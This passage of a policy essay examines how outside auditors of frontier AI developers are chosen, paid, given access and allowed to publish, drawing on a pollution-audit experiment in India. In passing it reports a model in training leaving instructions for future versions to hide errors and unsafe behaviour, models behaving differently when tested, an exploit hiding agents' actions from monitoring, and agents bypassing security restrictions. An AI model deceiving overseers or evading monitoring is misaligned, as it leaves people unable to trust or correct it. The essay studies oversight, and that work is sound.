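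Anthropic's distinction between new and known auditors has some logic. A new auditor is more likely to misread a result, and the company has no experience of how they handle secrets. A right to comment would address misreadings, and a right to redact would protect secrets. A right of approval also lets the company block a competent report, at the stage when the public, too, knows least about the auditor. It also gives new auditors a reason to be agreeable, since they need a good relationship with the company to get better terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and served as a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

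### When a trade secret is also evidence

The information developers want to keep secret is often the evidence auditors need. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. The overlap affects even questions that OpenAI wants answered. Constantin reports that OpenAI, in its September principles, asks assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception. An auditor can hardly answer that without studying how OpenAI trains its models, which is among the things the company most wants to protect.

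How much a redaction harms the reader's understanding depends on what remains. Suppose the auditor of Larkspur, the invented developer, writes: "One attack pattern got past the safety filters on 46 of 50 harmful requests. A single tester found it in 12 hours, using the version now on sale." Her draft then gives the pattern word for word, and Larkspur asks her to remove it. She should agree, because the reader will still know how often the filters failed, how much effort the attack took and which version she tested. A second auditor can try to break the same product, or a government institute can receive the pattern in confidence and repeat the test. Once Larkspur has repaired the filters, she can publish the pattern.

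Suppose the report also contains this finding: "Larkspur's training did not reward deception. We examined 10,000 randomly chosen training episodes and found none in which a deceptive answer earned a higher score than an honest one." Larkspur asks the auditor to remove the number of episodes and how she chose them, because rivals could learn about its training programme. The published version reads: "Larkspur's training did not reward deception. We examined training episodes and found no cause for concern."

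Nobody outside can check that, because the training data is private and a second auditor cannot repeat the work. The missing sample size matters a great deal. If an auditor draws 40 episodes at random and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad episodes could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 episodes, the limit falls to about 0.03%. If Larkspur picked the episodes, neither calculation applies. The shortened text could describe any of these three cases, although Larkspur may have made its request in good faith.

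A compromise is often possible, such as describing the sample as "more than 5,000 episodes, drawn at random by the auditor". A rival would learn little from this about the size of the programme, and a reader could still put the limit at about 0.06%. The sampling method is hardly a trade secret. Larkspur has a better case for withholding the episodes themselves, which a reader can do without if she trusts the auditor to have read them properly.

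OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets Apollo explain the effect of redactions. According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This ban is valuable but hard to enforce, because the same number can be both genuinely confidential and embarrassing, and only the developer knows which reason prompted the request.

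A columnist in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The company could still correct errors and supply more evidence. Using such a reviewer for trade secrets would mean showing them to one more outsider, which developers want to avoid. But the reviewer would need to see only the disputed passage and enough context to judge it, which is much less than the audit itself exposes.

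## The case for auditors working inside with employee-like access

An auditor must decide what to ask for without knowing what the company has. Supporters of embedded evaluation are more concerned with this problem than with disputes over redactions, which arise only after she has found something worth redacting. They want her to have roughly the same code, records, tools and contacts as an employee studying the same question.

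### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (whether models pursue what their developers intend) in training processes and finished models. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," Amodei wrote.

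Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" was a "great idea" and added, "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He promised details soon.

Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, as Reuters reports. Amodei wrote that the access would be "ongoing", and Nolan (2026) described it as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

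Amodei argued that developers should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up, and he wanted embedded evaluators as part of that plan. Companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down unless somebody can check them. Someone who works beside the training team can probably tell whether the company is training a much stronger model than the ones it has released, which an outsider who tests released models cannot. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

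### What an auditor can find from inside

Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An auditor with an employee's access can look up what the company left out.

OpenAI found and disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who received only the finished model might never have seen those instructions, whereas an auditor with the training records could have searched for more of them. The article also mentions research by Apollo and OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they detected that they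 were being tested. Records of ordinary work inside the company are therefore useful, because a model is less likely to take ordinary work for a test.

An auditor on site can also follow decisions. When Anthropic announced an agreement with the consultancy Accenture in September, it said embedded evaluators could watch models take shape, follow the decisions that govern how staff build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees, according to passages quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In his essay, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei promises checks "at the level of nuts and bolts" on whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

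At Larkspur, the invented developer, the auditor read the rule that a security team must approve every release, but never met the engineer who had skipped the approval. An embedded auditor could compare the list of releases with the list of approvals. She might also hear about the skipped approval from someone at the next desk, without having known to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes this point about interviews in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, where she says employees "tell you what you're missing".

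The two three-week stays of 2026 support part of this argument. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood found the exploit that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These flaws were unknown even though OpenAI's own staff worked with the systems every day. But at both companies the researchers had come to test the monitoring, so they found flaws in an area they were already examining. The larger claim, that embedded auditors will notice problems nobody thought to put in scope, still rests mostly on reasoning.

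### Anthropic's terms for METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced its first agreement on terms close to those promised. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

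Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question really requires them.

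Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It says it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the withheld information. METR had not commented when CNA's article appeared. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the terms come close to what Amodei promised.

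Other auditors at Anthropic have less access. The company is developing three tiers. Auditors in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second. In mid-October, METR was using the third tier, while SecureBio was in the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one element of AI legislation.

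### OpenAI's four agreements

Ten days after the pledges, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles for outside assessors that Constantin describes. It said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements on that basis with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). Access depends on what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, so no assessor automatically gets all of them.

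Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards. It can also send its own questions to model checkpoints. It plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

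METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

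Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

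Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected the conclusions. Readers of most audits do not know what access the auditor was refused, so this disclosure is one of the best terms in any of the four agreements. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

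But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests catch deception in released models but miss it in an internal one, the public will read only about the success. The board committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so people who oversee the company would at least learn of the failure.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it runs. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This looks to thezvi a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps repair a training run is badly placed to judge the result independently.

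The table compares the agreements as the assessors, OpenAI and the press have described them. A dash means that these accounts don't specify the term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do the models' internals reveal about training and unwanted behaviour? |
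| Team | Six people | – | Staff approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and rewards, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
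| Staff contact | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers who can provide context | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may say whether this mattered | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
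| Publication | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations | May publish its findings | A report on released models only; full findings go to the board committee | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

### How Apollo's terms would work

A hypothetical case illustrates Apollo's rules on what employees say. An OpenAI engineer knows that her team switched off a monitoring system for one weekend while AI agents were working. This gap in monitoring matters because Apollo is examining the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

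Whether the engineer can tell Apollo depends first on whether OpenAI has selected her as one of the employees Apollo may speak with. Apollo can suggest candidates. If she has been selected, she can mention the weekend. If she hasn't and approaches Apollo anyway, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, so she cannot use this route to raise a concern without her employer knowing.

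If she does tell them, Apollo still cannot publish anything based on her remark alone. It can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off. This rule has a sensible purpose, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours.

OpenAI may decline to attest. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A reader would learn that Apollo had found no attempt at subversion but could not settle something relevant to the question.

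Apollo might instead find the gap in the records and report it in the draft. Under the redaction terms, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the system's name or details of how it works, but not to remove the finding merely because it is embarrassing. Apollo could also explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

When Apollo asks for records, OpenAI may refuse if sharing them is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data just because they could be unfavourable. Apollo will find this commitment harder to enforce than the ban on redacting unfavourable findings, because it knows what its own draft said but may not know that a record exists.

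Apollo can tell readers about a refused attestation or a damaging redaction, but not what an engineer would have said in a private conversation that never happened.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI announced the agreements. Von Arx said the scopes were very narrow and only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also noted that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. That is a serious omission, because messages record what people thought at the time, before anyone knew an auditor would ask.

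Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, even though Altman had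 already promised far more.

Transluce also says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, even though it has just signed the agreement and has reason to speak well of it. This supports the criticism from the dismissed employees, who may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs. The dismissals may also discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them.

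OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

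The lack of standards explains why terms vary, but not why OpenAI's were so limited. OpenAI could have followed Anthropic, which had announced broader terms a month earlier, or METR, which had just proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The promise of deeper access is easier to believe because OpenAI and Transluce plan to hold an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. It would cover more models and include information on how test results influence release decisions.

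On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, in either the access auditors get or the work they do. The first job Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators was to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments does this. They examine models, training and tests. According to thezvi, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal with the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

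### Too much to read, and too close to the staff

Even with full access, a small team cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents.

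Krell offers no data, but the Hugging Face investigators ran into this problem. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. This is a good argument for some of OpenAI's narrower scopes, since a few people can probably examine one training run properly, although that only helps if the problem is in that run.

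Another objection is that auditors who work among a company's staff may come to share their outlook. They eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, hear a reasonable explanation for each odd result, and learn which questions everyone there considers settled. After some months, an auditor could stop asking those questions without anyone pressuring her to.

There is little evidence so far for or against the objection that long stays inside AI developers make auditors less critical. The stays at Anthropic and OpenAI that had ended by November lasted three weeks or less. Afterwards, METR and Redwood reported flaws, and the Hugging Face investigators published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents. A few weeks inside evidently did not stop these auditors from criticising their hosts, but the objection concerns much longer stays. METR's team had been at Anthropic for less than two months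 by early December, and any loss of critical distance would be hard to detect from outside. METR admitted that its wish for future access affected some of its drafting, but that points to a different problem, because an auditor can depend on a company's goodwill without working in its offices.

The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's arrangement than to OpenAI's. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues, which makes it more likely that someone will mention a problem, but also makes it harder for the team to write something that will hurt those people. An Apollo researcher at OpenAI, who may speak only to selected employees for four months, runs less risk of this but will probably hear less.

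Banks' resident examiners rotate, as Krell notes, and rotation is a common way to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banking is imperfect. A bank's examiners work for a public authority, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. METR's team also has to keep its work separate from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it excludes the colleagues most likely to notice that the team's judgement has shifted. Anthropic could reduce that risk by giving the same records to a second METR team that had not worked on site, and letting it reach its own conclusions before it read the first team's report.

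## The case for auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay

A developer can give an auditor the same access as an employee and still drop her if it dislikes her report. Some critics therefore care less about how much she can see than about who chooses her, who pays her and who decides whether she returns. They don't consider her independent if the developer controls any of these, however honest she is.

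Developers' choice of auditors can bias audits even if every auditor is honest and none gives in to pressure. Suppose that many developers like Larkspur choose among five auditors, who differ only in how readily they call a borderline finding serious. The strictest gives a warning in 90% of borderline cases, and the others in 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the developers choose at random, half of them get a warning in the first year. The other half keep their auditors, who warn in only 34% of borderline cases in the second year. The developers that get no warning that year keep their auditors again, and the rate falls to 26% in the third.

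In practice, developers don't have to choose their first auditors at random, because they can read what each auditor has written before. Auditors also know that the developer decides whether to invite them back.

### The open letter of September 18

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that test AI systems or study how to test them. The signers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, all in a personal capacity. Reuters reported that the letter had more than 200 signers by October.

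The first of its five conditions is independence. Auditors should keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, an auditor that works inside a leading developer should not be owned or governed by any such developer, have "other significant commercial business" with these developers, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

The arrangement should also meet four other conditions. Developers should bring in several auditors with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Auditors should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only temporary redactions on narrow grounds, and to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. They should have the same access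 as a senior employee who does comparable work.

These terms are demanding, but they still let a developer choose its auditor or pay a fixed fee. An auditor could meet the first condition in full and still owe its appointment to the company it examines. Several signers run or work for organisations that do such audits, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and some of them would have lost work under a stricter rule on selection. That may have nothing to do with the wording, since a letter with so many signers can include only what they all accept.

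### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded auditor on the day the letter appeared. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

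Anthropic chose the auditor and pays directly for its work. It defended this by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, and said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". The defence is partly reasonable, because no pooled fund was ready to pay in September 2026, but it also implies that direct payment is second-best.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to defend, because it seems to conflict with the letter's ban on other significant business. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the partnership would help large companies move from AI trials to full-scale use. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for such use, Accenture's consultants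 would have to explain the finding to clients they had advised to use it.

A large consultancy like Accenture can survive the loss of one client, which a small nonprofit with a single big contract might not. But size does not guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen was also large, and it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Tech Policy Press recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud.

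None of this shows that Faculty's findings will be lenient, and there is no sign that its pay depends on them. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms could also apply to Faculty.

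### METR and its critics

METR has gone further than most auditors to avoid taking developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations such as Pew and Packard, pooled charitable funds and wealthy individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers.

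Free use of a model is worth money, and a developer could withdraw it. But the tokens METR spends on testing the developer's own model are closer to access than to income, because METR's staff cannot take them as pay. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering are a more ordinary subsidy.

METR's critics mostly object to its social and financial ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses one kind of tie but leaves others, such as those to Anthropic's investors.

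The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes a fuller case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He maps links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund auditors, and staff move between the companies, charities and auditors. He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He also uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest against it: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

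A map of links cannot show that anyone slanted a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his point is the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever individuals intend. But some links matter much more than others. A donor who gave away his shares years ago has little influence over a report, while a pending job offer from the company under audit could have much more.

Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in a report METR published in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone on the team works for the developer "simultaneously". The recorded answer, "No", was accurate. METR included the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but under the standard it could have answered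 that question without mentioning them. He also names Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher who had left OpenAI and later worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

This gap is easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could call for the same disclosure and also cover talks about possible jobs. METR could still use people who have worked at developers, who are often the ones who know where to look.

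An auditor's ties to a developer's rival raise a separate problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

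### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on who should choose and pay the auditors of AI developers. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed the audit system for some plants and kept it the same for others.

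Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, although the rules included some safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

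The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers drew lots to put 233 plants under the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
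- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers measure how inaccurate ordinary auditors' reports were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the surprise checks found 59% over it. Auditors put 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks legal but not suspiciously clean, while the checks put only 19% there.

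Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors reported readings within the limits about 29 percentage points more often than the checks showed. Under the new system, that gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points, but some false reporting remained.

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report readings within the limits at plants that had not chosen or paid them than at plants that had. The firms' skills and character were the same at both kinds of plant, so the difference came from the terms they worked under.

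Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

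The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed these plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

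### Why the four changes came together

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they had reasons to expect that single changes would fail. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors have the same motive to be known as lenient. Random assignment at the old price would not pay auditors enough to take the measurements. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. Repeat checks alone deter little while a reputation for leniency still wins clients.

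There is suggestive evidence about the effects of two of the parts. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, despite a falling trend, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been checked. Neither comparison was randomised, and there are no separate estimates for assignment or central payment.

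That gap matters a great deal for AI because METR takes no fee but works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. The Gujarat experiment had no comparable group, so it doesn't show whether an unpaid auditor whom the company can decline to invite behaves more like the old auditors or the new ones.

Research on credit ratings isolates the effect of payment somewhat better. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would be expected to produce a similar gap however much business was at stake, so the pattern points to payment as the cause. This evidence is still weaker than an experiment, because companies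 that bring in more business may differ in other ways.

Applying the Gujarat results to AI developers requires care. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, and the median repeat check came ten days after the audit. AI audits have few measurements that can be repeated this way. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that two honest auditors could reach vastly different estimates, and a repeat check would not show that either had done anything wrong. Simple counts, such as how often a set of harmful requests gets past a filter, would be much easier to check. Gujarat's auditors were also inventing data, which nobody has accused METR or Apollo of doing. The worry about AI auditors concerns their tone, their emphasis and which questions they postpone, and a repeat check would catch little of that.

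Gujarat is still a warning against relying only on qualifications, limits on repeat engagements and the threat of losing a licence, because auditors there made up readings while all three safeguards were in force.

### Pooled funds, assignment and an oversight board

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is an AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Developers would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the auditors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. It would set entry requirements for auditors, limit how long they could work with one company, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

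Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on the Accenture work, four times the top of that range.

Control of the fund is a bigger worry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and supply the first money. If developers also had a say in which auditors qualified, they could jointly choose their auditors, as each now does alone. They could also stop paying. The Gujarat pool used money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies will keep funding auditors who embarrass them.

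The table sets these arrangements side by side. A dash means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | – |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors; developers give free tokens | – |
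| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | A second reviewer, in outline |

A third body can assign auditors without handling any money. It might keep a list of qualified organisations and pick one at random for each audit, while the developer pays a standard fee. This prevents a gradual shift towards lenient auditors, because no auditor's next job depends on the company it has just examined. Purely random assignment may work poorly for AI, since an auditor needs weeks to learn a developer's systems and an expert on biological weapons cannot replace an expert on monitoring. Duflo and colleagues anticipated the first problem in financial auditing and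 suggested assignments of more than a year.

In 2021 Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, proposed an oversight board that would certify auditors, set standards and supervise their work. She also proposed a national incident reporting system that would show where audits were most needed. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes the plan, in which a regulator would also arrange access to company data for certified auditors. American law created a similar board in 2002 for the auditors of public companies, with power to investigate and fine them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Such a board can punish an auditor who breaks the rules, but it has little basis for acting against one who favors the company on a close call.

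### Testing public products without permission

Auditors are most independent when the developer doesn't know about them. Anyone with an account can test a public model, and the developer doesn't choose them, pay them or see a draft of their findings. However, their testing may violate the terms of service.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Larkspur's public chatbot will help with fraud. She writes 500 requests, but Larkspur's automated system closes her account when she sends the fortieth. The system worked as intended, because her requests look exactly like a criminal's. But she cannot finish the study, and if she opens a second account, she may face a legal threat.

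In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or pursue people who test in good faith, and for direct channels to report what they find. The signers included Percy Liang of Stanford, the journalist Julia Angwin and Raji. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they believed that broad bans on misuse were having a "chilling effect" on research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that outsiders could have an impact only through "gotcha" moments, when they catch a company out in public.

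Outside auditors have some reason to fear legal action. Raji told Stanford HAI that some companies have brought civil suits, or criminal charges under anti-hacking laws, to stop them from gathering data. A developer's promise not to ban or sue auditors would remove those threats, but the developer could withdraw the promise later, and it would not bind prosecutors. Raji therefore wants the law to protect auditors.

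A safe harbour needs limits. The British institute's agents nearly harmed real people in July 2026, even though the institute is a government body with professional staff. It would be reckless to protect any test by anyone who claimed good intentions. A safe harbour could instead cover tests that researchers run on their own accounts and equipment, provided they report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. That would allow most of what the 2024 signers seem to have had in mind.

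### Too few auditors, and no way in

The main objection is that few organisations can audit an advanced AI model, and uninvited ones cannot get access to the models that matter most.

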